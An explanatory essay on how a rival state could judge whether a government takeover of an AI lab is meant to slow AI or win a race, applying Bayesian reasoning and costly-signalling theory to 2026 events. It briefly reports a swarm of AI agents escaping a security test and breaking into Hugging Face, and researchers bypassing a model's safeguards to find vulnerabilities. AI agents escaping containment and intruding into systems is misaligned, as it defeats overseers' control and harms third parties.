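# How a rival state could tell a government takeover of an AI project meant to slow AI from one meant to win a race

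## What a government seizure of an AI project is, and why its purpose is hard to see from abroad

A government seizes an AI project when it takes the power to decide what the project trains, runs and releases, whether or not it also buys the company. No government had fully seized a leading AI company by December 2026, but officials, executives and lawyers now discuss the possibility openly. They have two opposite purposes in mind: stopping or slowing work that the government thinks is dangerous, and getting stronger AI sooner than other states.

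Whether a takeover is meant to slow AI or to win a race matters a great deal to a rival, meaning a state that competes with the seizing government in AI and has to decide how to respond. But both kinds of takeover begin in much the same way, and the rival sees only the beginning, from a distance.

### The technology in brief

A modern AI model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and the software that uses them. During training, chips process enormous quantities of text and practice tasks, and a program adjusts the weights a little at each step to improve the model's performance. Inference means running the finished model, for example to answer a question or write a program. The same data centres can do both.

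"Compute" means the calculation that AI chips do, or the chips themselves as a resource. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication. The largest runs use more than 10^26 FLOP, a one followed by 26 zeros. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time.

A model's weights are easy to copy. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model without help from the company that trained it, so a government with the weights already has much of what it would want from owning the company.

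### From a compulsory order to full ownership

A government takeover of an AI project is usually called nationalization. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a June 2026 analysis in the Cairo Review, treats that word as partly misleading. On its account, the important questions are who has custody of a model, who may release it, who gets access to it and who makes the final decisions. Formal seizure of a company is only the most extreme form of government control.

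A government can take control of an AI project to different degrees, starting with compulsory orders. In the United States, the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to put national defence work first. How far that power extends over an AI company is unsettled. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, concludes that the answer depends on what exactly the government demands, and that the statute's ambiguities help both sides. A government can also control releases by deciding who may use a model, while leaving the training alone. It can take shares in the company, or take custody of the weights by moving them to its own machines or posting its own people around the company's machines. It can also buy or expropriate the whole firm.

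How much of a company someone owns is a poor guide to how much control they have over it. *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026) gives the example of a company with 100 million shares at $2 each. Seizing all the shares would cost $200 million, but seizing 51% would cost only $102 million and give the same power to hire and fire the board. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has planned a more extreme structure for its stock market listing. One special share lets a trust appoint most of the board and another carries 50.1% of the votes, but neither has any claim on the company's economic value. A government that seized those two shares would control a company with a target valuation of $1.4 trillion, and might owe only a small fraction of that in compensation. Porcaro concedes that the approach would be novel, that shareholders would sue, and that a court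 might want Congress to have approved it. Even so, a foreign analyst who watches only for a government purchase of the company could miss a takeover carried out this way.

A seizure begins at the point along this range where the company is no longer in charge, such as when a government order determines what it may train next, even if its ownership doesn't change. A duty to report large training runs falls short of seizure because the company still makes the decisions.

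### Three motives and one set of first acts

A seizure is safety-motivated if the government takes over the project to stop or slow development it thinks is dangerous. It is race-motivated if the government wants to reach stronger AI before other states or put it to military use. A government can also have mixed motives, wanting to stop the dangerous part and keep its lead. For example, it might halt work on a model that helps build its own successor while its intelligence agencies keep using the current model and its trade officials keep denying chips to everyone else.

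The most likely takeover is probably one meant both to slow AI and to win a race. People who publicly argue for control over AI often want both. The Cairo Review criticizes Anthropic for publicly arguing both that advanced AI needs strong safety governance and that the United States should keep a decisive advantage over China. Stronger evidence that AI is dangerous improves the argument for American controls on China, but it also gives Beijing more reason to regard American AI companies as part of a national security project.

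A government that seizes an AI project would probably take the same first steps whether it wants to slow AI or win a race, because a dangerous model and a valuable one need much the same protection.

| First act | Reason under a safety motive | Reason under a race motive |
|---|---|---|
| Guards at data centres, networks cut off | Prevent the theft or escape of a dangerous model | Prevent the theft of a valuable one |
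| Secrecy about what the model can do | Avoid showing others how to build it | Avoid showing others how far ahead it is |
| Staff bound to stay | Stop them from restarting the work elsewhere | Keep the team together and at work |
| Chips gathered in one place | Make them easier to watch and switch off | Make a larger training run possible |
| Foreign users shut out | Limit misuse | Deny the model to competitors |

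The legal route is no more informative about a seizure's purpose. Porcaro imagines several occasions for a seizure, including a technology that is nearly finished and hard to control, a bioweapon from the company's own laboratory, a new war, and a government that simply wants an AI company. The reason hardly affects the mechanics, since the same two shares change hands each time.

A government's motives can also change after the takeover. A government that seizes a project to stop it still holds the weights, the chips and the people, which is everything it would need to restart the project under a new president or after a setback abroad. So a government that sincerely means to slow down does little to convince a rival by pointing to its guards and locked doors. It would also have to do something that a racing government would sacrifice too much by copying.

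### The security dilemma

Steps a state takes for its own safety can alarm its neighbours, who arm in response and leave everyone less safe. The political scientist John Herz named this the security dilemma in 1950. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that it is worst when attack has the advantage over defence and observers cannot tell an offensive posture from a defensive one.

A seized AI project clearly meets the second condition, and it may well meet the first. A model that finds flaws in software can help engineers repair them or intruders exploit them. According to reports cited in the Cairo Review, the US National Security Agency (NSA) was using Mythos, Anthropic's most capable model, to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks by early June 2026.

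Even before any seizure, the dilemma shows in how each side interprets the other. The Cairo Review reports that Chinese analysts take the presence of Anthropic engineers at the NSA as proof that Washington will not let a private company's safety commitments get in the way of national security. American analysts often assume that China's private AI companies in effect belong to the state. The review says both readings may be accurate but are incomplete, because both governments are struggling with a technology that is at once a commercial product, a weapon and a hazard.

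Suppose a government seizes an AI project to slow it down, but a rival state thinks the aim is to win a race. As a precaution, the rival will speed up its own programme, and perhaps skimp on testing or consider sabotage. When the seizing government sees this acceleration, its officials who wanted to slow down lose the argument, and it starts to race as the rival had feared. If the danger that prompted the seizure was real, everyone is then exposed to it.

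If a rival mistakes the start of a race for a slowdown, it will wait or slow its own work while the other side trains its models. It may not discover the mistake until it is months behind an adversary whose models can break into its networks. That loss falls mainly on the state that was too trusting, and its defence ministry will fear it more than contributing to an arms race. Rivals will therefore tend to assume that a takeover is meant to win a race unless they have reason to think otherwise.

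### How far the United States had moved by December 2026

American policy in 2026 stopped well short of a seizure and did not point in one direction.

The year's first confrontation was between Anthropic and the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense. Anthropic supplied Claude for government use, including classified work, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted the model for "all lawful purposes" (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until that Friday to yield. The department threatened to declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk" or to use the Defense Production Act to make it adapt its model to military needs (Axios, *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards*, 2026).

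Anthropic refused, and the department chose the label, applying it under two laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's views on AI safety. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority thought it reasonable for the Pentagon to treat a supplier's limits on use as a risk to military operations. The government never took control of the model, but it did punish a company for keeping safety limits, and an analyst in Beijing could fairly count that as a sign of how Washington would use a project it did control.

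In June, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government ordered the company to bar all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 is the public version of Mythos 5, with the same underlying model and much stronger safeguards. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it shut off access for every customer. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the government's letter cited national security authorities but gave no specific details of the concern.

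It later emerged that the government had imposed the controls because Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, but the company still trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic also promised government evaluators earlier access to future models and a significant amount of compute.

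That account is about misuse, and the evidence makes it fairly convincing, although most of the detail comes from the company. It looked different from abroad, because the order used export control law, sorted users by nationality and came without an explanation, and because selected American organisations got Mythos 5 back first. The Cairo Review expected Beijing to see the episode as further proof that American AI companies belong to a security apparatus, and hardly as a safety dispute. The episode also showed how little ownership matters, since the government held no shares in the company but still caused it to withdraw a frontier model from customers all over the world.

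The idea of the government taking actual shares became public the same month, though White House officials had reportedly been discussing it with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for more than a year. President Trump confirmed that officials were considering government stakes in the big AI developers, and spoke of the public becoming "a partner with the companies". *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a plan in which OpenAI would donate equity to a fund that might pay dividends to households. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a 50% stake that week. As of July, OpenAI had reportedly offered a stake, and Anthropic had not discussed one (PYMNTS, *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm*, 2026). These proposals were mostly about sharing profits. A 50% stake could also bring control, but the discussion doesn't reveal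 how a government would use it.

In September, Washington responded to a run of AI safety failures with self-regulation. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page that Trump called "morally binding". It provides for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing, and notes a vague reference to future laws. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines that followed in December: an internal safety team, an outside auditor and a plan for technical controls by 31 December, then minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027.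 The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

### Why a Chinese takeover would show less

China has less need to seize AI companies because it can direct them without taking ownership. It does this through security reviews, data rules, model registration, government purchasing, compute allocation and informal guidance from officials, an approach the Cairo Review calls "state steering". Formal expropriation could drive away the engineers and weaken the commercial incentives that made the companies useful. Even in a crisis, the Cairo Review expects Beijing to begin with tighter licensing, compulsory government access, a deeper Communist Party presence inside the company and limits on foreign use of the company's models.

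Hardly any of that would leave the public traces that the American disputes left. Anthropic published its account of the Fable order the day the order arrived, sued over the blacklisting, and described its controlling shares in a public filing. A Chinese company under new instructions might keep its name and managers, but have an official in the building and a different list of approved training runs. An analyst in Washington could need weeks to notice the takeover before starting to work out its purpose.

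## Deciding which observations count as evidence of motive

An observation is evidence of motive only if it is more likely under one motive than the other. Most of what a rival state's analyst sees in the first week after a takeover will be useless for judging the motive. For example, a government would post guards at the data centres whether it wanted to slow AI or win a race, so seeing them should not change the analyst's opinion.

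### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of an observation is its probability if the takeover is safety-motivated, divided by its probability if the takeover is race-motivated. A ratio above 1 favours a safety motive, and a ratio below 1 favours a racing motive. An observation with a ratio of 1 is not evidence for either.

Suppose the analyst starts with a 20% chance that the takeover is safety-motivated. An official in Beijing who had watched the Pentagon punish Anthropic for its limits on military use might well start there, or lower. The government then does something that 90% of safety-motivated governments would do and 30% of race-motivated ones would do, which makes the likelihood ratio 3. Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

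(0.20 × 0.90) / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.30) = 0.18 / 0.42 ≈ 43%

Of 100 hypothetical takeovers, 20 are motivated by safety and 80 by a race. The government performs the act in 18 of the safety-motivated takeovers and 24 of the race-motivated ones. An analyst who sees the act knows only that this takeover is one of those 42, so the probability of a safety motive is 18 out of 42, or 43%. Although the act is three times as likely under a safety motive, the analyst should still think a race motive slightly more probable, because race-motivated takeovers are four times as common. An analyst with several independent observations can multiply their likelihood ratios together.

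The probability that the motive is safety depends much more on the share of racing governments that would perform the act (30%) than on the share of safety-motivated governments that would (90%). Raising the 90% to 100% increases the probability only from 43% to 45%. Raising the 30% to 60% reduces it to 27%, and lowering the 30% to 5% increases it to 82%. Analysts would therefore learn more by asking how often a racing government would perform the act than by asking the more natural question of whether the act fits a safety motive.

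Nobody has a record of past AI seizures from which to count how often each motive produces a given observation, so these frequencies are judgements, which can be self-serving. Yarhi-Milo, a political scientist who studies how states assess their adversaries, argues that personal biases and organizational interests affect which indicators observers find credible. A state's political leaders and its intelligence agencies can therefore look at the same adversary and trust different evidence. A partial remedy is to write down the ratios between these frequencies before any takeover happens. Otherwise, an official who already believes a government is racing can dismiss a halt in training by deciding afterwards that racing governments often stop training.

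### When an act separates the two kinds of government

The best guide to those percentages is what an act would cost each kind of government. Call the value of being believed G. A government gains something real by persuading its rival that it took over a project for safety, because the rival may then hold back from speeding up its own programme or sabotaging the other side's. If a government would perform an act only in order to be believed, it will go ahead when the act costs less than G and refrain when it costs more. The act therefore separates the two kinds of government when:

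cost to a safety-motivated government < G < cost to a race-motivated government

Suppose G is 10, and a safety-motivated government loses only 4 by giving up a large training run, since it wanted the run stopped anyway, while a racing government loses 15. Giving up the run leaves the safety-motivated government 6 ahead, so it does so, but would leave the racing government 5 behind, so that government keeps training. A rival that sees the run abandoned can therefore tell that the government is safety-motivated.

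Now suppose an act costs each government 5. Each comes out 5 ahead, so both perform it. If the act costs each of them 12, each would lose 2, so neither performs it. In both cases the two governments behave alike, so the rival can't infer motive from expense alone. If a government spent billions on burying a data centre inside a mountain, its rival would learn only that it could afford to. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) gives the general rule that a credible signal has to be costly to a dishonest sender but need not be costly to an honest one.

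In practice, the two groups of governments will not separate this neatly, because the loss from giving up the training run varies within each group. Perhaps 30% of racing governments could give it up at a loss of less than 10, for example because they have a second project elsewhere, and perhaps 90% of safety-motivated governments could do the same. These are the percentages used in the worked example.

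The condition also assumes that every government gains equally from being believed, but a racing government probably gains more. If it deceives its rival into pausing, it gets what an honest government would get, plus months of training while the rival is paused. If that makes being believed worth 18 to the racing government, it will accept a loss of 15 to be believed, and giving up the run no longer distinguishes it from an honest one. The analyst has to compare each government's loss with that government's own gain.

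### Acts that can carry the cost

Political scientists have sorted governments' acts by how believable they are for more than half a century. Jervis's *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970) distinguished signals from indices. Signals are what a government says or does to convey its intentions, often with little effort. *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics* summarises indices as aspects of behaviour that are too hard to fake or are inherent to the actor. A president's speech about the dangers of AI is a signal. The daily work of the seized project's engineers is closer to an index, if the rival can find out what they are working on.

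An act becomes weaker evidence of a government's motive once the government knows that others are watching for it. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, asks how easily an AI company could fake a signal, and whether the signal keeps its meaning once companies have a reason to send it. Rosenstock also argues that declarations of good intent cannot work as signals by themselves, and that outsiders may read any visible act as a signal whether or not the company meant it as one. The same applies to governments, because a rival that announces what would convince it also tells a racing government what to imitate. The rival should therefore list only acts that would slow a race even if the government performed them insincerely.

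*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) divides costly signals into two types. Leaders tie their hands when they arrange to suffer later if they break their word, typically by making a public promise that voters would punish them for breaking. They sink costs when they spend money at the outset that they cannot recover whatever happens, for instance by mobilizing troops.

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that Fearon's two types differ in when the cost falls and in whether it depends on what the government does next. These properties give four combinations, and Quek named the two that Fearon had not, installment costs and reducible costs. A government that builds a nuclear base abroad commits itself to installment costs because it will have to guard and maintain the base for years. It incurs a reducible cost when it pays now for something that will repay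 the expense if it keeps its word.

In October 2023, Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied all four mechanisms to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The table lists their examples alongside the results of Quek's experiments.

| Mechanism | When the government pays | AI examples from CSET | Credibility at zero, low and high cost (Quek, 0 to 6) |
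|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its word | Public commitments to test models, votes in international bodies | 4.45, 4.18, 4.91 |
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does next | Licensing and registration rules, large testing facilities | 3.42, 2.99, 4.27 |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does next | Continuing verification, tools that account for the use of chips in data centres | 4.00, 3.85, 4.35 |
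| Reducible costs | Now, but it recovers them if it keeps its word | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret | 3.11, 4.04, 4.95 |

*Decoding Intentions* is about AI policy in general, and several of its examples would fail the separation test after a takeover. A racing government also wants large testing facilities, since it needs to know how good its models are. It would also pay for interpretable models, because engineers can fix faults more easily in a system they understand. Licensing rules mean little once the government that issues the licences also runs the project. Chip accounting does much better, provided that the rival can check the records, because honest records would expose a government that was still training but do little harm to one that had stopped.

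A takeover also makes one kind of evidence much less useful. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* describes matching words and actions from government and industry as a powerful source of costly signals. Agreement between a government and an independent company is informative because either could have contradicted the other. A seized company speaks under orders, so the analyst should give very little weight to its endorsement of the official story.

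Quek's experiments give some indication of how large a gesture has to be to be credible. In December 2017, 1,707 American adults read about a Country X that threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Quek varied the type of signal and whether it cost X nothing, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, then asked how likely X was to carry out the threat. With tied hands, sunk costs and installment costs, a signal that cost 2 was no more credible than a free one. Only reducible costs made a difference at that level. Even at a cost of 10, the gain from installment costs over a free signal was not statistically significant, perhaps because people discount payments that a government has yet to make.

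The signals in Quek's study were threats, and the subjects were members of the public with no access to intelligence reports, although Quek cites an earlier study in which elites responded to costly signals much as ordinary people did. With those limits in mind, the results suggest that a government with honest intentions should prefer one large act to a series of small ones. Fearon had suspected this, reasoning that a half-hearted signal may reveal that the sender is unwilling to send a bigger one.

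The Cuban missile crisis shows why reducible costs can be persuasive. Quek recounts that just before Khrushchev proposed a settlement on 26 October 1962, he received intelligence reports, including one that the United States had ordered hospitals to prepare for casualties. A government that was bluffing would have had less reason to give that order, because the empty beds would be wasted without a war. A government that has seized an AI project could do something comparable by leasing the project's chips to hospitals and banks on long contracts, with heavy penalties for taking them back. The rent would compensate the government as long as the halt lasted, but it would owe the penalties if it reclaimed the chips to resume training.

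### Why reassurance is harder than a threat

Most of the examples so far concern governments that want to look dangerous. A government that seizes an AI project for safety has the opposite task, which political scientists call reassurance. Kydd (2000) used a formal model to show that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. That difference in willingness meets the separation condition. Kydd discussed the model in light of Mikhail Gorbachev's policy at the end of the Cold War. Gorbachev withdrew Soviet troops from Afghanistan and began withdrawing them from eastern Europe, and a leader who still hoped to dominate those places would have lost far more by leaving.

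Leaders can also put their own careers at risk. *Getting Your Message Across*, a 2021 dissertation by Bowen, examines nine cases of Soviet reassurance and argues that American policymakers believed the Soviet leaders who made themselves politically vulnerable. If that holds for AI, the analyst should find out who in the seizing government's capital opposes the decision. A president who halts a project over the objections of the defence ministry and the president's own party risks more than one whose generals support the halt. Still, the evidence on reassurance is thin. Yoder and Haynes (2020), who tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments, remarked on how little empirical work there was.

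Yoder's later article explains why states find reassurance difficult. One obstacle is that a state which expects to grow stronger has good reason to behave well until it does, even if it is hostile. In the early 2000s China cooperated with American-led institutions, but a hostile China would have done the same in order to keep growing unopposed. American observers could not tell whether China was hostile, and Washington hedged. Similarly, a government whose best model is six months from completion would give up little by behaving well for those six months. The analyst should therefore give more weight to acts that would still disadvantage the government when the model was due to be ready.

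Reassuring a rival is also risky for honest governments. A state that cuts its forces to reassure one rival exposes itself to others, and so does a state that stops its leading AI project. A safety-motivated government will not make a dramatic gesture if it would lose more from the gesture than it would gain from being believed, so the absence of one is weaker evidence of a race than it seems. Leaders also cannot easily commit themselves by promising restraint. Yoder cites experiments in which audiences punished leaders less for breaking assurances than for backing down from threats, or did not punish them at all. A president's public promise to slow down is credible only if people with power at home want the slowdown and would punish the president for abandoning it.

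The hardest of Yoder's obstacles for an AI analyst is that a state can be harmless on one issue and hostile on another. China's claims in the South China Sea might be about natural resources, military power, control of trade or national identity, and the United States cares much more about some of these than others. A state with hostile aims has reason to claim a motive its rival does not mind. A government with mixed motives might halt work on self-improving AI out of sincere fear, but if that government's cyber units kept using current models, the rival's networks would be no safer. The analyst should therefore estimate the motive behind each threatening activity separately, instead of giving the whole government one score.

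Yoder suggests ways that reassurance could still work, and the rival can carry out one of them itself. It can adopt a limited hedge and keep it in place whatever the other side does. A hostile state then gains less by pretending to be friendly, because it will meet some opposition anyway. In the earlier example, being believed was worth 18 to the racing government, so it would give up 15 to fake restraint. Suppose a modest, permanent hedge cuts that value to 12, and cuts the value to a safety-motivated government from 10 to 6. The racing government would no longer give up 15 to fake restraint, but the safety-motivated one would still give up 4 to show it, so restraint would again distinguish the two. If the hedge were so large that being believed was worth only 3 to the safety-motivated government, even an honest government would have no reason to show restraint.

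### If motives cannot be known

Some scholars think it is a mistake to try to infer a rival's motives from evidence. The political scientist Sebastian Rosato argues in International Security's *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (2015) that great powers cannot be confident about one another's intentions. Only a handful of people know a state's plans for using force, and they have reasons to hide them. Behaviour is poor evidence of intentions because states seldom disarm enough to prove they are peaceful, and most weapons can be used for both attack and defence. Historians with access to the archives still disagree about whether Imperial Germany wanted security or domination. Even a correct judgement can become outdated when a new leader takes office or a new technology changes what is possible.

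Rosato adds that a state's goals reveal little about its plans, since a state that only wants security may decide to get it by eliminating its rivals. A rival that correctly identified a safety motive could therefore still be threatened, because a government that sincerely believed advanced AI could kill everyone might stop its own project and then sabotage everyone else's.

*Intentions in Great Power Politics*, Rosato's 2021 book, extends the argument to periods of supposed mutual trust, such as German-Russian relations in Bismarck's time. Its chapter *Against Optimism* challenges the idea that many weak clues can add up to a dependable one. That idea deserves some suspicion, since a government running a deception would plant clues that agree with one another. Other scholars have contested Rosato's pessimism, including Glaser, Kydd and colleagues, whose reply, *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?*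 (2015), appeared in the same journal.

Rosato argues persuasively that a rival cannot be confident about motive, particularly over a period of years. But the rival can still use uncertain evidence to decide how much to hedge. If the evidence raises the probability that the takeover is meant to slow AI from 20% to 43%, that can reasonably change the decision, even though the analyst still thinks a race more likely. Rosato's argument is a stronger objection to ending the hedge altogether.

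A government can also make its rival's safety depend less on motives. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with clarifying the difference between commitment and signalling, which scholars had often confused. A signal changes what the rival believes about a government, while a commitment changes what that government can do or the consequences it would face for doing it. Suppose a government dismantles equipment that would take nine months to replace, and its rival could see the rebuilding start and would need six months to respond. The rival is then fairly safe from a sudden race, even if it has misjudged the motive and even if a more ambitious president takes over the following year.

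A government that means to slow down should therefore choose restraints that would also hold back a successor who wanted to race. Legal promises are weak restraints, since Rosato is right that nobody can force a great power to keep them. Physical restraints are stronger, but they weaken over time. The seizing government still has the weights and the engineers, and if better methods reduce the number of chips a training run needs, a nine-month delay could shrink to four months. The rival would have to keep recalculating how much warning it has.

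## Reading the takeover order and what comes with it

In the first days after a takeover, an analyst abroad can read the government's order and see whom it puts in charge and what else it announces that week. Nearly all of this comes from the government whose motives are in doubt, and its officials will have thought about how foreigners will read it. A few parts are still good evidence, because they commit the government to something that would badly hurt its chances of winning a race.

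### The order and the people who carry it out

An order that gives safety as its purpose is weak evidence that the government wants to slow AI. Almost every government acting for safety would say so, but so would many that meant to race, because the claim is easy to make. A government that says it wants to beat its rival is easier to believe, although a president who wanted a halt might talk about winning to get the order past a hostile legislature.

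The legal power a government uses is also weak evidence of its purpose, because officials tend to use whichever law works fastest. The June order against Fable 5, for example, used export control law to deal with a weakness in the model's safeguards. One exception is Title III of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president pay companies to expand production. A government that wanted to stop a project would have little use for it.

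The analyst learns most from the order's prohibitions, and should read the exceptions to them first. One government might ban all training runs above a certain size until the legislature votes to allow them again. Another might put all training under the direction of its defence minister. Both would have full control of the project, but only the first would have given up the large training runs it would need to race. An exception for national security would let it resume them.

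Putting a civilian agency in charge is weaker evidence of a plan to slow AI than it may seem. In January 1947 the United States moved its nuclear weapons work from the army to the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, and the US stockpile grew from about a dozen bombs that year to about 300 by the end of 1950. Putting the defence ministry or an intelligence service in charge points more clearly to a race, though the government may have chosen the ministry because it already had guards and secure buildings.

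An appointee's powers matter more than their title. Making a well-known safety researcher director changes very little if they cannot stop a training run. Resignations deserve more attention than appointments, because staff decide for themselves to resign and may explain why. If the engineers who build larger models leave while the safety researchers stay, the project has probably changed direction. It probably hasn't, or not in the way the government claims, if the safety researchers leave and complain in public. A government with either motive might require all staff to stay, which would remove this evidence.

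### Chips, armed forces and other companies

A frontier project orders its chips many months ahead, and a buyer that cancels loses its place in the queue. Cancelling would therefore set back a racing government much more than one that wants less training. A large cancellation would also appear in the chipmaker's accounts, which the government doesn't write. An emergency budget for more chips suggests a race, but less strongly than a cancellation suggests a slowdown, because the government could use the chips for inference.

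Chinese commentators already read American spending this way. In *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, a survey of AI's development and governance, Zhou Li (周力, 2026) describes the $500 billion Stargate data-centre programme as a bid to consolidate America's advantage. Zhou discusses it together with the Treasury's idea that leading AI companies should put about 5% of their shares into a vehicle chosen by the government. If Washington seized a project and kept its chip orders, readers in Beijing could readily explain the seizure as another such bid.

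Rules on military use are informative mainly when they are strict. Zhou cites foreign press reports that American forces used generative AI to select targets in operations against Iran, so a Chinese analyst would start by assuming that a seized American model had military users. An order barring the armed forces and intelligence agencies from the model would surprise that analyst, because it would deny a racing government much of what it seized the project for. The lack of a ban shows little, because many safety-motivated governments would also keep using existing models for defence while they stopped work on new ones.

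The best single test in the first week is whether the government also stops training at other domestic companies and at military laboratories. A government that thinks a certain kind of training is dangerous should be just as worried when a competitor does it as when the seized project does. A racing government would rather leave the competitors running, or merge them into the seized project to pool their chips and engineers. A merger can look like a halt because the smaller companies do stop training, so the analyst has to find out where their chips and staff went. A safety-motivated government might still need a few weeks to reach everyone, especially if it began with a company that had just had an accident.

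Governments may also announce measures against the rival in the same week, such as tighter limits on chip exports. The rival will feel these more than anything else in the package, but they are weak evidence of motive. A government that is racing wants to hold its rival back, and so does one that has stopped its own project, because otherwise the rival may build the model the government feared.

The table puts rough numbers on these judgements. The percentages are illustrative.

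| Act in the first weeks | Safety-motivated governments that would do it | Race-motivated governments that would do it | Likelihood ratio if it happens | Likelihood ratio if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States a safety purpose | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Puts a civilian agency in charge | 60% | 30% | 2 | 0.57 |
| Gives safety specialists the power to stop training | 70% | 20% | 3.5 | 0.38 |
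| Cancels the project's chip orders | 40% | 5% | 8 | 0.63 |
| Bars its own military and intelligence agencies from the model | 30% | 5% | 6 | 0.74 |
| Stops all other domestic frontier projects without absorbing them | 70% | 10% | 7 | 0.33 |
| Announces nothing new against the rival | 40% | 25% | 1.6 | 0.8 |

If the government does the first three things in the table, the analyst should use one ratio for the whole package, because the same few officials probably planned all three. A racing government that wanted a disguise would do them together, since they require little sacrifice. If 45% of safety-motivated governments and 15% of racing ones would adopt the package, its ratio is 3, which raises a 20% probability of a safety motive to 43%. Multiplying the separate ratios of 1.5, 2 and 3.5 would give 10.5 and raise the probability to 72%, but that calculation wrongly assumes that the acts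 are independent.

The analyst should therefore count everything the government planned together as one act, and count separately only what other people decided, such as the engineers' resignations. A government that means to slow down doesn't need to put much effort into wording. It should cancel the chip orders, keep its own armed forces away from the model and stop every domestic project, preferably all in the first takeover order.

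### A call to slow down with export controls attached

No government has yet announced a package like this, but a company proposed something similar in September 2026, and China responded within two days. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). One reason was that AI was doing more and more of the work of building its successors. The other was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped from a security test and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the entire internet.

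The plan had three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, which Anthropic promised to allow at once. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei said pacing did not mean halting training, and companies could do it "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

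That last promise was meant for Americans, and it is a bad one to make to a rival, who wants to see a sacrifice. Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei urged Washington to block sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking machinery to China, stop smugglers, and prevent Chinese users from renting computing power in data centres abroad, Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quoted the sentence that probably did the most damage, in which Amodei predicted that these measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". Amodei also wrote that pacing AI development worldwide would require China's cooperation.

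### How China and President Trump responded

The mildest reply came from foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun, who did not reject a slowdown as such. He said on 14 September that all parties should work together on AI, and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt AI governance (ABC News, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, 2026).

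The commerce ministry was harsher. According to Stan, it called the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", but the ministry may not have been talking about the essay. ABC News linked similar language, about an American "monopoly of the AI industry", to a dispute that began before the essay, when US security agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting the abilities of American models. Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reported the ministry's objections on 10 September.

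The Global Times, a state-backed newspaper, attacked the essay most directly. Its editorial called the proposal a "Cold War playbook" whose real aim was to curb China's AI development and shut China out of global AI governance. In the newspaper's report, the technology commentator Xiang Ligang called it contradictory to admit that pacing needed China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic faces growing competition from Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, who once worked with Amodei, said that companies gain from making AI sound dangerous, because a company that governments regard as "strategic infrastructure" is worth more.

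Two days later, the newspaper published *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), which quoted Chinese experts on the split between American executives who wanted to slow down and politicians who did not. House Speaker Mike Johnson had said that a moratorium would cost the country its competitive edge over China, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had stressed staying ahead. The experts thought both camps wanted to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said "They all want others to slow down while they keep running," and predicted that no American company would really slow down.

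Ma's prediction was too strong, since Anthropic did delay a training run, which Amodei (2026) announced in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. But the reasoning behind it is sound, because a leader gains from a slowdown that binds everyone else, so its call for one is weak evidence of fear. Karpf (2026) likewise noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, an American critique, that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow.

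The larger difficulty is that some experts see containment both in an American call to slow down and in a refusal to do so, so they treat the call as no evidence either way about American intentions. Nothing Americans said about slowing down could have changed these experts' minds, though an act that required sacrifice still might.

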